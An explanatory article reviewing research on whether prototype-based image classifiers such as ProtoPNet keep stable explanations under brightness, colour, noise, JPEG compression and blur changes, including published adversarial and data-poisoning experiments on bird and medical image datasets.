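# Testing whether prototype-based image classifiers give stable explanations under brightness, colour, noise, compression and blur changes

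## How prototype classifiers explain a decision, and what continuity asks of them

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to a class by comparing parts of the picture with example parts from its training. The user sees which parts of the picture matched, which training examples they matched, and how many points each match added to the class. The network calculates its answer from these matches, so the explanation comes with the answer. Most other explanation methods are "post hoc", meaning that they take a finished network with no readable inner workings and try to establish which pixels drove its answer. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) lists medical uses on X-rays, MRI scans, mammograms and CT scans, where a doctor may well want to inspect the evidence before trusting the label.

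A *prototype* is a learned feature pattern that users see as a patch of a training image, and whose presence in a new image counts as evidence for a class. A *part-prototype network* classifies an image by checking which prototypes are present and where. *Continuity* is the property that slightly changed inputs receive nearly the same explanation. If someone brightens a photograph of a bird a little, a person still sees the same head and wing, so we would expect the network to use nearly the same evidence. However, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that JPEG compression and specially crafted noise disrupt the matches of ProtoPNet, the network that made the approach popular. *ProtoQuant* (2026), which proposes a newer network of this type, still describes this problem, noting that a slight change to the input may activate a different set of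 prototypical parts.

Much of the testing uses photographs of birds. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (CUB), gathered 11,788 pictures of 200 species from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with 60 pictures for most species. Five online workers marked the positions of 15 body parts in each picture, and the dataset gives the median of their clicks as the true position. Each picture also has a box around the bird and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour. The part positions make CUB useful for testing continuity, because researchers can use them to check whether a prototype that matched the beak still matches it after a change. Some of the species look almost the same even to expert birdwatchers, so a classifier has to rely on small details. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the pictures also occur in ImageNet, the much larger photo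 collection on which these networks usually get their first training, so a test bird may not be entirely new to the network.

### One woodpecker, step by step

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet and illustrated how it works with a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The picture is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. It first goes through the *backbone*, an ordinary image-recognition network such as ResNet-34 without its last layer, plus two small extra layers. The backbone turns the pixels into a *feature map*, a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, although its numbers also depend on pixels well outside that square.

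ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 for CUB, and each is a vector of the same length as the vectors in the feature map. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance to all 49 cells and converts each distance into a similarity, with smaller distances giving higher values. These values form a *similarity map*, a 7 by 7 grid that records how strongly the prototype matches each location. Only the largest value in the grid, the *similarity score*, goes on to the classifier. It measures how strongly the prototype is present in the picture, regardless of where. For the woodpecker, one prototype had its maximum on the head, with a score of 6.499, and another had its maximum on the wing, with a score of 4.392.

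The last layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. Training begins with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. A later stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that classifying a bird as a woodpecker depends on the presence of woodpecker parts and hardly at all on the absence of sparrow parts. At a weight of 1, the head and the wing together contribute 10.891 points. The softmax function then turns the 200 totals into probabilities, and the classifier chooses the species with the highest total.

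Using prototypes tends to lower accuracy slightly. Chen and colleagues classified between 76.1% and 80.2% of cropped CUB pictures correctly, depending on the backbone. The largest drop from the same backbone without prototypes was 3.5 percentage points, and two of the six backbones did better with prototypes.

### Where the prototypes come from and what the user sees

The network learns the prototypes together with the backbone. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training objective contains two terms that shape the prototypes. A cluster term pulls at least one cell of every training picture close to some prototype of the right species. A separation term pushes the picture's cells away from the prototypes of all other species.

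At this stage a prototype is a list of numbers that corresponds to no actual picture. The next step, *projection*, links it to a training image. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes this step as searching the training images for the one closest to the prototype. ProtoPNet searches only images of the prototype's own species, then overwrites the prototype with the vector of the nearest patch. The prototype is then identical to the representation of part of a real photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that overwriting does not change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a short way and the winning species leads by a wide enough margin. The last stage of training refits the weights of the final layer.

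To draw the explanation, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the new photograph, keeps the top 5% of pixels, and puts the smallest rectangle around them. It does the same for the training picture that supplied the prototype. The user gets one row per prototype: the new photograph with its rectangle, the patch from the training picture, a heat map, the similarity score, the weight and the resulting points.

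The numbers in such a row are faithful by construction, because the classifier used them to produce the class. The rectangle is less certain, because enlarging the map only works if a cell's position in the grid still corresponds to the same position in the picture after many layers of processing. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, regard this assumption as a key disadvantage of the method and use a different technique that traces the score back to the pixels. For continuity, this means an explanation can change in its scores, in the location of the match inside the network, or only in the drawing that the user sees.

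Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues changed the design in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021). Their network, ProtoPool, lets species share a pool of 202 prototypes for all of CUB. It also subtracts the average of the similarity map from its maximum, so a prototype scores highly only if it matches one narrow area.

### How sharply a match can drop

ProtoPNet converts a squared distance d² into a similarity with the formula

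similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001 a perfect match gets 9.21, and the value sinks towards zero as the distance grows. At that setting the woodpecker's head, with its score of 6.499, lies at a squared distance of about 0.0014 from the prototype. Chen and colleagues also show a clay-coloured sparrow whose head scored 3.954 against a prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Those scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31.

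Now suppose that a slight change to the photograph raises d² by 0.04. The effect depends heavily on where the match started:

| d² before | d² after | Score before | Score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.61 | 3.04 | 34% |
| 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 3% |

Because the score is logarithmic, it is close to −log d² when d² is well below 1 and well above ε, so the change in score depends on the ratio of the new squared distance to the old one. Increasing d² from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies it by five and lowers the score by about 1.6 points, while increasing it from 1.00 to 1.04 multiplies it by only 1.04 and barely changes the score.

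Equal steps in *squared* distance are not equal steps in feature space, so the close match in the table moved 0.124 away from its prototype while the distant one moved only 0.02. But even if the distant match also moved 0.124 directly away, its score would fall by 16%, less than half the relative loss of the close one. The effect of the same shift in feature space tends to be largest for the prototypes that the user sees, because an explanation displays the highest scores, and high scores sit on the steep part of the curve.

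Taking the maximum of the map can also make the explanation unstable. Suppose a prototype scores 3.95 on a bird's head and 3.90 on its belly, and noise lowers the head's score by 0.1 without changing the belly's. The similarity score drops by only 0.05, to 3.90, and the class will almost certainly stay the same, but the rectangle jumps from the head to the belly. Stability measured from scores alone would be near-perfect despite this jump.

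### What continuity requires

The standard definition of continuity comes from the Co-12 list, a set of twelve qualities of a good explanation whose names all begin with "co". *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, compiled the list from earlier literature. Nauta and Seifert applied it to part-prototype networks.

| Quality | What it concerns |
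|---|---|
| Correctness | whether the explanation is true to the model |
| Completeness | how much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Consistency | whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Continuity | whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | whether it distinguishes this outcome from others |
| Covariate complexity | how hard its features are to understand |
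| Compactness | its size |
| Composition | its format and organisation |
| Confidence | whether it includes information about certainty |
| Context | its relevance to the user's needs |
| Coherence | its agreement with prior knowledge |
| Controllability | how far a user can interact with it |

Nauta and Seifert describe continuity for part-prototype networks as the requirement that slightly perturbed inputs lead to the same explanation, "given that the model makes the ...". A *perturbation* here is a change made to a test image to measure stability. The condition matters because the explanation should change when the classification does. If brightening a photograph changes the model's answer from woodpecker to flicker, an explanation of the new answer based on the old woodpecker parts would be false. A test that doesn't separate such cases from the rest mixes wrong classifications with unstable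 explanations.

Nauta and Seifert's condition is somewhat looser than the one in the original review, which covers small variations "for which the model response is nearly identical". A network's predicted class can stay the same while its probability falls from 95% to 55%. That meets Nauta and Seifert's condition but arguably not the original one, and some change in the evidence would then be appropriate.

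They care about continuity because data may come from several sources with slightly different image characteristics, and an explanation that holds for one source should hold for the next. They recommend *augmentation*, changing the training images so that the model learns to tolerate such differences. One later network, PIP-Net, includes agreement between two augmented views of an image in its training objective.

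Continuity concerns whether an explanation stays stable, and it is easily confused with accuracy under perturbation, which has been studied for longer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built two widely known tests on ImageNet pictures. One measures how often a classifier is still right when noise, blur, weather or compression degrades the picture. The other measures how often its answer stays the same under very small changes, whether or not the answer was right. Neither test examines explanations. In medical imaging, *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture* reports that a network for detecting wrist fractures kept an accuracy above 81% after JPEG compression had shrunk the files by 90%, while blur did more harm than other disturbances at similar image quality.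 Such a result is reassuring about the diagnosis but does not show whether the network still based it on the same part of the bone.

In a part-prototype network, the class totals are weighted sums of the similarity scores, so if every score barely moves, the totals barely move either. But the totals can also stay the same when individual scores change a lot, because the changes can cancel. For example, if the woodpecker's head score fell from 6.5 to 4.4 and its equally weighted wing score rose from 4.4 to 6.5, the total would be the same, but the main reason for the answer would have switched from the head to the wing.

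Consistency is a separate property from continuity. A trained part-prototype network is in principle deterministic, so it returns the same explanation for the same file every time. Retraining it from another random start, or with the training images in another order, may produce different prototypes. Consistency across training runs therefore concerns how explanations of the same image vary between models, while continuity concerns how one model responds to changes in the image. A network could do well on one and badly on the other. Nauta and Seifert mention that the way ProtoPool's prototypes spread over the classes differs negligibly between runs, which is encouraging for replication but doesn't show how the explanations respond to changes in lighting.

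Continuity also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. A prototype that matched the same patch of sky in every version of a picture would be perfectly stable. Chen and colleagues found that some of ProtoPNet's prototypes do correspond to background, and they added a pruning step to remove them.

### Seven small changes to a picture

Schlinge and colleagues test continuity with seven perturbations: brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, noise, JPEG compression and blur. None of these moves anything in the picture, so the test can include location. A prototype located on the beak before the change should still be there afterwards.

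The first four are *photometric changes*. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* contains the arithmetic of a commonly used implementation. Each colour value in an ordinary image file lies between 0 and 255.

- *Brightness* multiplies every value by the same factor and cuts off whatever exceeds the limit. An increase of 10% turns 100 into 110, but 250 can only become 255, so detail in very light feathers may vanish.
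- *Contrast* moves every value away from the average grey of the whole picture, or towards it. If that average is 100, an increase of 10% turns 200 into 210 and 50 into 45.
- *Saturation* does something similar with colour, pixel by pixel. It compares each pixel with its own grey version and exaggerates or reduces the difference. A yellow pixel with red 200, green 180 and blue 40 has a grey value of about 170, and 10% more saturation makes it 203, 181 and 27. At zero saturation the photograph is black and white.
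- *Hue* rotates all colours around the colour wheel by the same angle. A tenth of a full turn takes pure yellow to a yellowish green. Greys have no hue and stay as they were.

Noise adds a small random amount, positive or negative, to each value separately, which makes the picture look grainy. JPEG compression divides the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns only roughly. Strong compression leaves block edges and ripples beside sharp lines, but mild compression is hard to notice. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which softens edges and texture.

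The classes determine how large such a change can be and still count as slight. CUB's attributes include 15 choices for belly colour alone. A hue shift that would be harmless when telling cars from boats might make a yellow-bellied bird look like another species to a birdwatcher, and a different explanation would then not be a fault.

Such differences arise unintentionally. Hendrycks and Dietterich trace Gaussian noise to low light, motion blur to a fast-moving camera, and brightness changes to daylight intensity. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) compared a classifier's predictions on photographs of the same object taken by different phones under the same conditions, and found 14–17% instability. Differences in compression could account for about 5–10%, and differences in the processing that turns raw sensor readings into a picture for about 14%. The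 phones' operating systems and processors made very little difference.

Hospitals have the same problem with the scanners that digitise tissue slides, because each scanner's optical components and sensors give its pictures their own colours, contrast and texture. For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 480 tissue samples on five scanners each, so that the pictures of each sample differed only in the scanner used. The differences between scanners were easy to miss when the researchers pooled all the pictures, but most of the scanners separated clearly when they compared each picture with a reference scanner's picture of the same sample. A model that outlined areas of tissue, trained without any style changes to its images, produced outlines with an average Dice score of 84.9 between scanners, where 100 means identical. As with the phones, this is evidence about outputs and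 not explanations, but it shows that everyday differences in equipment are large enough to affect a network.

*Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance* examined slides converted from a scanner's own format, MRXS, to DICOM, the general standard for medical images, in a process that compressed them again. People saw no difference at the resolutions used for diagnosis, but AI models could distinguish the two versions. Heat maps of what influenced the models suggest that one cue was sharpness, with sharp regions indicating the original file and slightly unsharp ones the converted copy.

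## JPEG compression and crafted noise: the 2021 ProtoPNet experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues at ETH Zurich were the first to directly test whether ProtoPNet's explanations survive changes that a person would barely notice. They ran two experiments on CUB, one with JPEG compression and one with noise that an algorithm computed separately for each picture. The experiments support different conclusions, so together they don't prove that prototype explanations are fragile. The compression was already present in the training pictures of half the species, and the noise was the most damaging that the algorithm could find within a small limit on its strength.

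### The condition behind both experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it scores two image patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. Showing the user a pair of matching patches helps only if the user also sees the similarity, and for the same reasons. Otherwise the user would have to interpret the feature vectors from which the network computes its scores, and these come from an ordinary backbone that people can't interpret.

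The condition fails if the network gives a high score to patches that look nothing alike, such as a head and a stomach. The noise experiment tests for this. The condition also fails if the network gives a low score to patches that a person can hardly tell apart, which the JPEG experiment tests for.

Taken literally, the general condition is too strict. The heads of a clay-coloured sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow look much the same to most people, and a network that scored them the same could not use them to tell the species apart. Continuity is a weaker requirement because it compares a picture with a slightly changed copy of itself. Both experiments make that kind of comparison, so they are relevant to continuity even if one rejects the general condition.

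### Compressing half of the species

Hoffmann and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 200 CUB species and compressed their images at JPEG quality 20 out of 100, leaving images of the other species unchanged. They trained three ProtoPNets on the combined set, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as backbones. Similar differences in compression could arise by accident when a dataset combines images from several sources.

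The test uses a new picture of a species whose training images were compressed. If the network classifies a compressed version of the picture correctly, the researchers record the highest-scoring prototype and its score. They then give the network the uncompressed version and record the same prototype's score.

In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues print, the score drops sharply when the compression is removed, although the two versions look very similar. They also plotted the 75 highest scores for one picture per backbone to check whether every score shrank by the same factor, which would leave the same prototypes at the top of the user's list. The order changed, and the top few prototypes for the compressed picture were generally not the top few for the clean one.

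This part of the evidence is thin. The rankings come from three pictures, and the additional examples in the appendix are ones that the researchers describe as successful. They give no average over the test set, so the size of a typical drop is unknown. The accuracies do cover the whole test set:

| Backbone | Ordinary training, clean test pictures | Mixed training, same 100 species compressed in the test | Mixed training, clean test pictures |
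|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% |

The last two columns differ only in the pictures of the 100 compressed species, so those pictures, about half of the test set, account for the entire fall in accuracy. For ResNet-18, an overall fall of 35 points therefore means a fall of about 71 points on those species, so the network recognised at most about 29% of their clean pictures.

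### Compression as a clue to the species

The likely reason is that compression had become a clue to the class. In training, compression artefacts appeared only in pictures of 100 of the 200 species, so a network that detects them can rule out half of the candidates without using any features of the bird. This would also explain why the networks with mixed training did 2.6 to 4.7 points better than the ordinary ones on the partly compressed test set, even though compression had removed detail from half of the pictures. When the artefacts disappear from pictures of those 100 species, a network that relies on this clue would favour the other 100.

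Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the artefacts matter to the network's decisions and that the explanation does not show this. The user sees a rectangle around a bird's head next to a head from a training picture, with no sign that compression played a part, and will naturally assume that the match is based on the beak or the plumage. This omission would be a serious fault in a medical system, where a doctor may have no other way to notice that the evidence is wrong.

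This experiment shows that a ProtoPNet can learn a shortcut that its explanation hides, but not how JPEG compression affects a ProtoPNet with ordinary training. Testing that would require training on ordinary pictures and compressing only the test pictures, and the paper reports no such result.

Another problem with reading the experiment as a test of continuity is that continuity applies only when the predicted class stays the same, but Hoffmann and colleagues required a correct prediction only for the compressed version. The accuracies imply that the model misclassified the uncompressed versions of at least about 71% of the pictures that qualified for the ResNet-18 comparison, so we would expect their explanations to change.

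Detectors of AI-generated images have also learned to rely on JPEG compression, in their case by accident. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset in which the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are uncompressed. Detectors trained on it classified generated pictures as real once they were compressed. Compression might have erased the traces that a generator leaves, so the researchers also compressed real, uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. One detector recognised 80.45% of these as real before compression, 94.84% at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60, so it had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph.

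Grommelt and colleagues then removed the differences in compression and image size from the training data. The detectors became more robust to JPEG compression, and their accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points. The bias can also distort tests of detectors that were not trained on the dataset. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes one such detector that seemed to improve when the pictures were compressed. Saving all the pictures at the same quality beforehand halved this apparent gain.

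Grommelt and colleagues' control with the faces could be adapted to birds by compressing pictures of the 100 clean species and checking whether the ProtoPNet then assigns them to species in the compressed half. Hoffmann and colleagues do not report this test, but it would show directly how far the network relies on the artefacts.

### Moving a head prototype to the stomach

The noise experiment uses ProtoPNets with ordinary training, so it is free of the compression shortcut. Hoffmann and colleagues take a correctly classified picture and one of its strongest prototypes, for instance one that matches the bird's head. They then choose a place where the match would be absurd, such as the stomach. An algorithm changes the pixels in 40 small steps so as to increase

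average similarity at the stomach − average similarity at the head.

The crafted noise changes each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 stays between 92 and 108. The algorithm adapts *projected gradient descent*, a standard way of making a classifier give wrong answers, with the aim of changing the explanation but not the answer. It needs full access to the network.

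In the printed examples, the head prototype moves to the stomach and scores very high there. The model still classifies all the noisy pictures correctly. It can do this because the classifier receives a prototype's score but not its location, so the move misleads only the user.

The researchers tested the attack on 200 correctly classified test pictures, trying to move each of the five strongest prototypes. It succeeded on 99.5% of the pictures with ResNet-18 and on 93.0% with ResNet-34.

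These rates are high partly because the definition of success is generous. A picture counts if *any* of the five prototypes moves, so the rate for a single prototype could be anywhere from about 19% to 93% with ResNet-34. A move to any other patch also counts, so a shift from one part of the head to the neighbouring part counts as much as a shift to the stomach. No one checked which body part the new location covered. The percentages therefore measure how easily a match can be moved, but not how often the result would look absurd to a user.

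Sacha, Jura and colleagues later built a related test that alters only the area outside the prototype's rectangle and records changes in the prototype's location, score and rank (*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, 2023).

### Why crafted noise is not ordinary noise

By a rough calculation, noise crafted to change a patch's similarity to a prototype can be about 55 times as powerful as random camera noise that looks equally faint. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. Suppose that each value changes by 8 and that all of them affect the similarity equally strongly, some upwards and some downwards. In crafted noise, the direction of every change is chosen so that all 3,072 effects add up. With random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is only the square root of 3,072, or about 55 single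 effects.

Real networks are not this regular, so the factor of 55 is only an illustration, but it shows why the success rates can't be assumed to hold for grainy photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues did not compare the crafted noise with random noise of the same strength, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on the crafting.

Worst-case tests are still the right tests where someone might tamper with pictures on purpose. Also, if even a strong attack cannot move a prototype, random noise within the same limit is unlikely to. But a successful attack proves only that a harmful change exists, and such a change may almost never occur by chance.

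Studies disagree on whether ordinary classifiers are more or less robust than concept bottleneck models, which first predict named attributes, such as a yellow belly, and then derive the class from them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, attribute the disagreement to different kinds of perturbation and different definitions of robustness. Some of the earlier work measured whether the class stayed the same, and some measured whether the concepts did. These differences also matter for ProtoPNet, because the noise in that experiment changes the explanation without changing the class.

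### What the remedies cost

Hoffmann and colleagues tried a separate remedy for each problem. For the JPEG problem, they augmented the training data by giving every picture, whatever its species, a 50% chance of being compressed at quality 20. With ResNet-18, accuracy was then 74.70% on the partly compressed test set and 76.32% on the clean one, reducing the gap from 35 points to less than two. The other two backbones improved about as much.

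The rankings also became more stable. For the same three pictures, the scores of the top prototypes changed much less erratically between the compressed and clean versions, although the researchers say the problem did not disappear completely. They judged this from plots and report no number for it.

The augmentation exposed the network to compressed pictures of every species and also stopped compression from being a clue to the species. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. It therefore doesn't show that JPEG augmentation would stabilise the explanations of an ordinary ProtoPNet as much, because an ordinary ProtoPNet has no such shortcut to remove.

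The experiments used *adversarial training* against the crafted noise. Each training step first computes harmful noise for the pictures and then trains the network to classify the noisy versions correctly. This reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and 27.0% with ResNet-34, probably because it makes the features as a whole less sensitive to small pixel changes. It was not obvious beforehand that this would work, because adversarial training protects the predicted class, which this attack did not target.

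The costs of the two remedies are very different:

| Remedy | Backbone | Accuracy on clean pictures, ordinary training | Accuracy on clean pictures, with remedy | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG augmentation | ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 76.3% | not measured |
| JPEG augmentation | ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 77.7% | not measured |
| JPEG augmentation | VGG-19 | 76.4% | 76.3% | not measured |
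| Adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 56.3% | 99.5% → 34.0% |
| Adversarial training | ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 58.8% | 93.0% → 27.0% |

Nauta and Seifert say that both methods improve continuity but reduce accuracy. Adversarial training clearly reduced accuracy, by about 20 percentage points. With JPEG augmentation, the largest loss was 1.9 points, and ResNet-18 gained slightly. With one network per backbone, differences this small could be chance. On the partly compressed test set, the augmented networks scored about 5 to 6 points lower than the networks that had learned the shortcut, but the shortcut networks' extra accuracy came from recognising compression and would not help on pictures from another source.

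Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on the threat. Under attack, an ordinary ResNet-34 ProtoPNet classifies correctly and keeps all five top prototypes in place for only about 6% of test pictures (7% of the 79.6% that it classifies correctly). With adversarial training, the figure is about 43%. Without an attacker, the main effect of adversarial training is to raise the share of birds misclassified from 20% to 41%. For compression at least, the results suggest that the augmentation Nauta and Seifert recommend reduces accuracy only slightly.

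Other papers also report that adversarial training greatly reduces accuracy on clean pictures. Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, trained a ResNet-34 ProtoPNet this way and obtained 57.9% on clean CUB pictures, very close to the later 58.8%. The loss persists in newer work on other networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust ImageNet models reach between 50% and 84% on clean pictures, compared with 93.58% for the best ordinary model in the comparison, and that a substantial loss remains when the architecture is the same.

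Nakka and Salzmann propose a defence that needs less computation. They found that attacks on ProtoPNet often exploit background patches, or parts that look alike in several species. Their network therefore pushes the prototypes of different classes further apart and uses an attention mechanism to keep the background out of the decision. On a dataset of car models, with VGG-16 as the backbone, their prototype classifier got 83.8% of clean images right, and 32.9% under a strong attack designed to change the predicted class. An ordinary ProtoPNet got 84.5% and 0%. In an example with an albatross, the same prototypes kept the highest scores during the attack, although those scores dropped considerably. The accuracies are encouraging, but one example doesn't establish that the explanations are stable.

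Another approach is to limit directly how far the features can move. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, point out that an unrestricted backbone can turn an arbitrarily small change in the pixels into a large change in feature space. If the distance in feature space is never more than L times the distance between the pictures, and the classifier tolerates a shift of size r in feature space, the whole system tolerates a change of size r/L in the picture.

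They add random noise to each training picture and penalise the network whenever the features move further than the limit allows. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, which has to search for harmful noise at every step. On handwritten digits, their prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under an attack that almost completely defeated the networks without the penalty. However, they used small datasets and one whole-image prototype per class, and measured only accuracy. Limiting how far features move should also steady the similarity maps of a part-prototype network, but this still needs testing on bird images, measuring how stable the explanations are. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that features stay within the limit, because training checks only a random sample of changes.

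### Networks that someone has altered on purpose

In both 2021 experiments, the prototypes came from normal training on bird pictures. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, go further and manipulate the network itself. They credit Hoffmann and colleagues with being the first to question whether prototype networks are interpretable by design, and describe the 2021 work as an adversarial example plus a data poisoning attack. "Data poisoning" is a fair name for the JPEG experiment, which did its damage through the training set.

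Their first attack replaces the prototypes of ProtoViT, a newer part-prototype network, with patches from photographs of cars. The altered network still classified 77.8% to 85.7% of the CUB pictures correctly, depending on the backbone, compared with 84.5% to 87.2% for the original. One explanation matches a bird's eye to a headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Accuracy evidently depends much more on where the prototypes lie in feature space than on whether their pictures make sense to a person.

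The second attack targets PIP-Net on medical images. Baniecki and Biecek retrained the model so that a small pattern in a corner of the image switches the diagnosis, for example from benign to malignant, while the explanation stays close to the original. With the explanation disguised this way, the pattern changed the diagnosis in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset and the backbone.

These attacks require control of the training, so they do not show how an honestly trained network responds to a new camera or a compressed file. The disguised attack still matters for measuring continuity, because it changes the predicted class while barely changing the picture or the explanation. A test that compared only explanations would rate this network highly and miss the fault, which is detectable only if the test also records the predicted class.

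## Changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue: two early studies

A test that compares only explanations can miss a changed diagnosis. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) has the opposite limitation, because it reports how often networks still chose the right class after changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and perspective of photographs, but not whether their explanations changed. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) measures how similar changes affect the scores of individual prototypes. Nauta and colleagues wanted to learn which properties of a picture each prototype responds to, so they treated a fall in the score as information about the prototype, whereas a continuity test would treat it as a possible fault.

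### ProtoPShare: accuracy under colour changes

ProtoPShare, an earlier method from the group that made ProtoPool, also lets species share prototypes. It begins as a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per species. It then merges the most similar prototypes in small steps and retrains the last layer after each step. Two prototypes count as similar if they give nearly the same scores to all the training pictures, even when their vectors are far apart. In one case, 18 prototypes from 17 species were merged into a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

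A network with fewer prototypes has less other evidence to use when one match fails, so it might be more fragile. To check this, Rymarczyk and colleagues compared a ProtoPShare cut from 2,000 to 600 prototypes with a ProtoPNet cut from 2,000 to 1,400. Both used DenseNet-161 as the backbone.

They changed the colours with ColorJitter, a PyTorch function, at settings from 0 to 0.5 for hue and from 0 to 1 for brightness, contrast and saturation. The perspective change, which makes a picture look photographed from an angle, also ranged from 0 to 1. A ColorJitter setting is an upper limit on a random change. At a brightness setting of 0.4, the function multiplies all values by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4. At a setting of 1, the factor is between 0 and 2, so the picture may become almost black or lose all detail in its lighter half. A hue setting of 0.5 allows any rotation of the colour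 wheel. Therefore, only the lower part of these ranges contains slight changes in the sense of continuity.

The training pictures included rotated, skewed, flipped and sheared copies but none with altered colours. This stage of training therefore exposed the networks to distortions similar to the perspective change, but not to colour changes.

Rymarczyk and colleagues plot the results as ProtoPShare's accuracy minus ProtoPNet's. ProtoPShare did slightly better under the stronger perturbations, and they conclude that having fewer prototypes does not make a network more susceptible, which is reasonable for this backbone. In their abstract they go further and call ProtoPShare more robust than ProtoPNet, but a slight advantage in one comparison is weak evidence for that claim.

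The plot also shows only the difference in accuracy between the two networks, not how much accuracy either one lost. ProtoPShare with 600 prototypes classified 76.45% of unaltered CUB pictures correctly, but if both networks had dropped from about 76% to 40%, the difference between them would still be zero. The plot therefore can't establish Nauta and Seifert's summary that accuracy decreased slightly for both models even under large perturbations.

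### Why steady accuracy does not show steady explanations

Even if accuracy really had stayed the same, individual predictions could have changed, because accuracy is measured over the whole test set. Suppose a hue shift made the network misclassify 200 of CUB's 5,794 test pictures that it had previously classified correctly, and correctly classify another 200 that it had previously got wrong. Accuracy would be unchanged, although the network's answers would have changed for 400 pictures.

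The evidence behind an answer may change even when the answer stays the same, as with the woodpecker whose head and wing scores swapped. This can also happen when species share prototypes. For example, lower contrast might wipe out the match with the bright-belly prototype. If the 17 species that share it have equal weights for it, they all lose the same number of points and their order stays the same. The user would see one of the reasons disappear from the explanation, but the accuracy might not change.

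The network must compute every similarity map before it chooses a species, so the perturbation test already produced the data needed to check the explanations. Rymarczyk and colleagues would only have had to save the scores and locations for each picture and its altered copy, and compare them wherever the predicted species was the same. The combined test in QuanProto, which builds on both early studies, makes this kind of comparison.

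### How a change in score becomes an importance value

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues begin with a prototype that shows part of a white pelican. The picture alone does not show whether the prototype represents the white neck, the orange colour of the beak or the shape of the beak. Their method weakens one property of a photograph at a time and checks whether the prototype still matches.

They trained a ProtoPNet on CUB with 2,000 prototypes and DenseNet-121 as the backbone, which reached an accuracy of 77.42%. They then made five altered copies of each photograph:

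- *Contrast.* They averaged every colour value with the mean grey of the whole picture. If that mean is 100, a value of 200 becomes 150 and a value of 50 becomes 75.
- *Saturation.* They averaged every pixel with its own grey version, so a yellow pixel with red 200, green 180 and blue 40 becomes a dull 185, 175 and 105.
- *Hue.* They turned the colour wheel by half a turn, so that every colour became its opposite. The same yellow pixel becomes a blue one with the values 40, 60 and 200.
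- *Shape.* They cut the picture into 25 horizontal stripes, each about nine pixels high, and split each stripe at a random height. The upper part then moved 5 to 10 pixels sideways, to the left in one stripe and to the right in the next. Whatever left the picture on one side came back on the other. Outlines become jagged, but the bird as a whole keeps its form.
- *Texture.* They ran a noise-removal program that smooths away fine patterns, such as those of feathers, and mostly preserves the larger outlines.

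They did not alter brightness, because people recognise objects over a wide range of daylight but need contrast to see edges.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues also used ColorJitter for the three colour changes, with a value of 0.5. Given a single number, ColorJitter draws the strength at random from a range, but they describe a fixed change. Anyone repeating the study should therefore set both ends of the range to the same value.

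The importance of a property for one prototype and one picture is simply the fall in the similarity score:

local importance = score on the original picture − score on the altered picture.

As an example, take the red-bellied woodpecker's head, which scored about 6.5 in ProtoPNet's original illustration. The scores for the altered copies below are invented to show the arithmetic:

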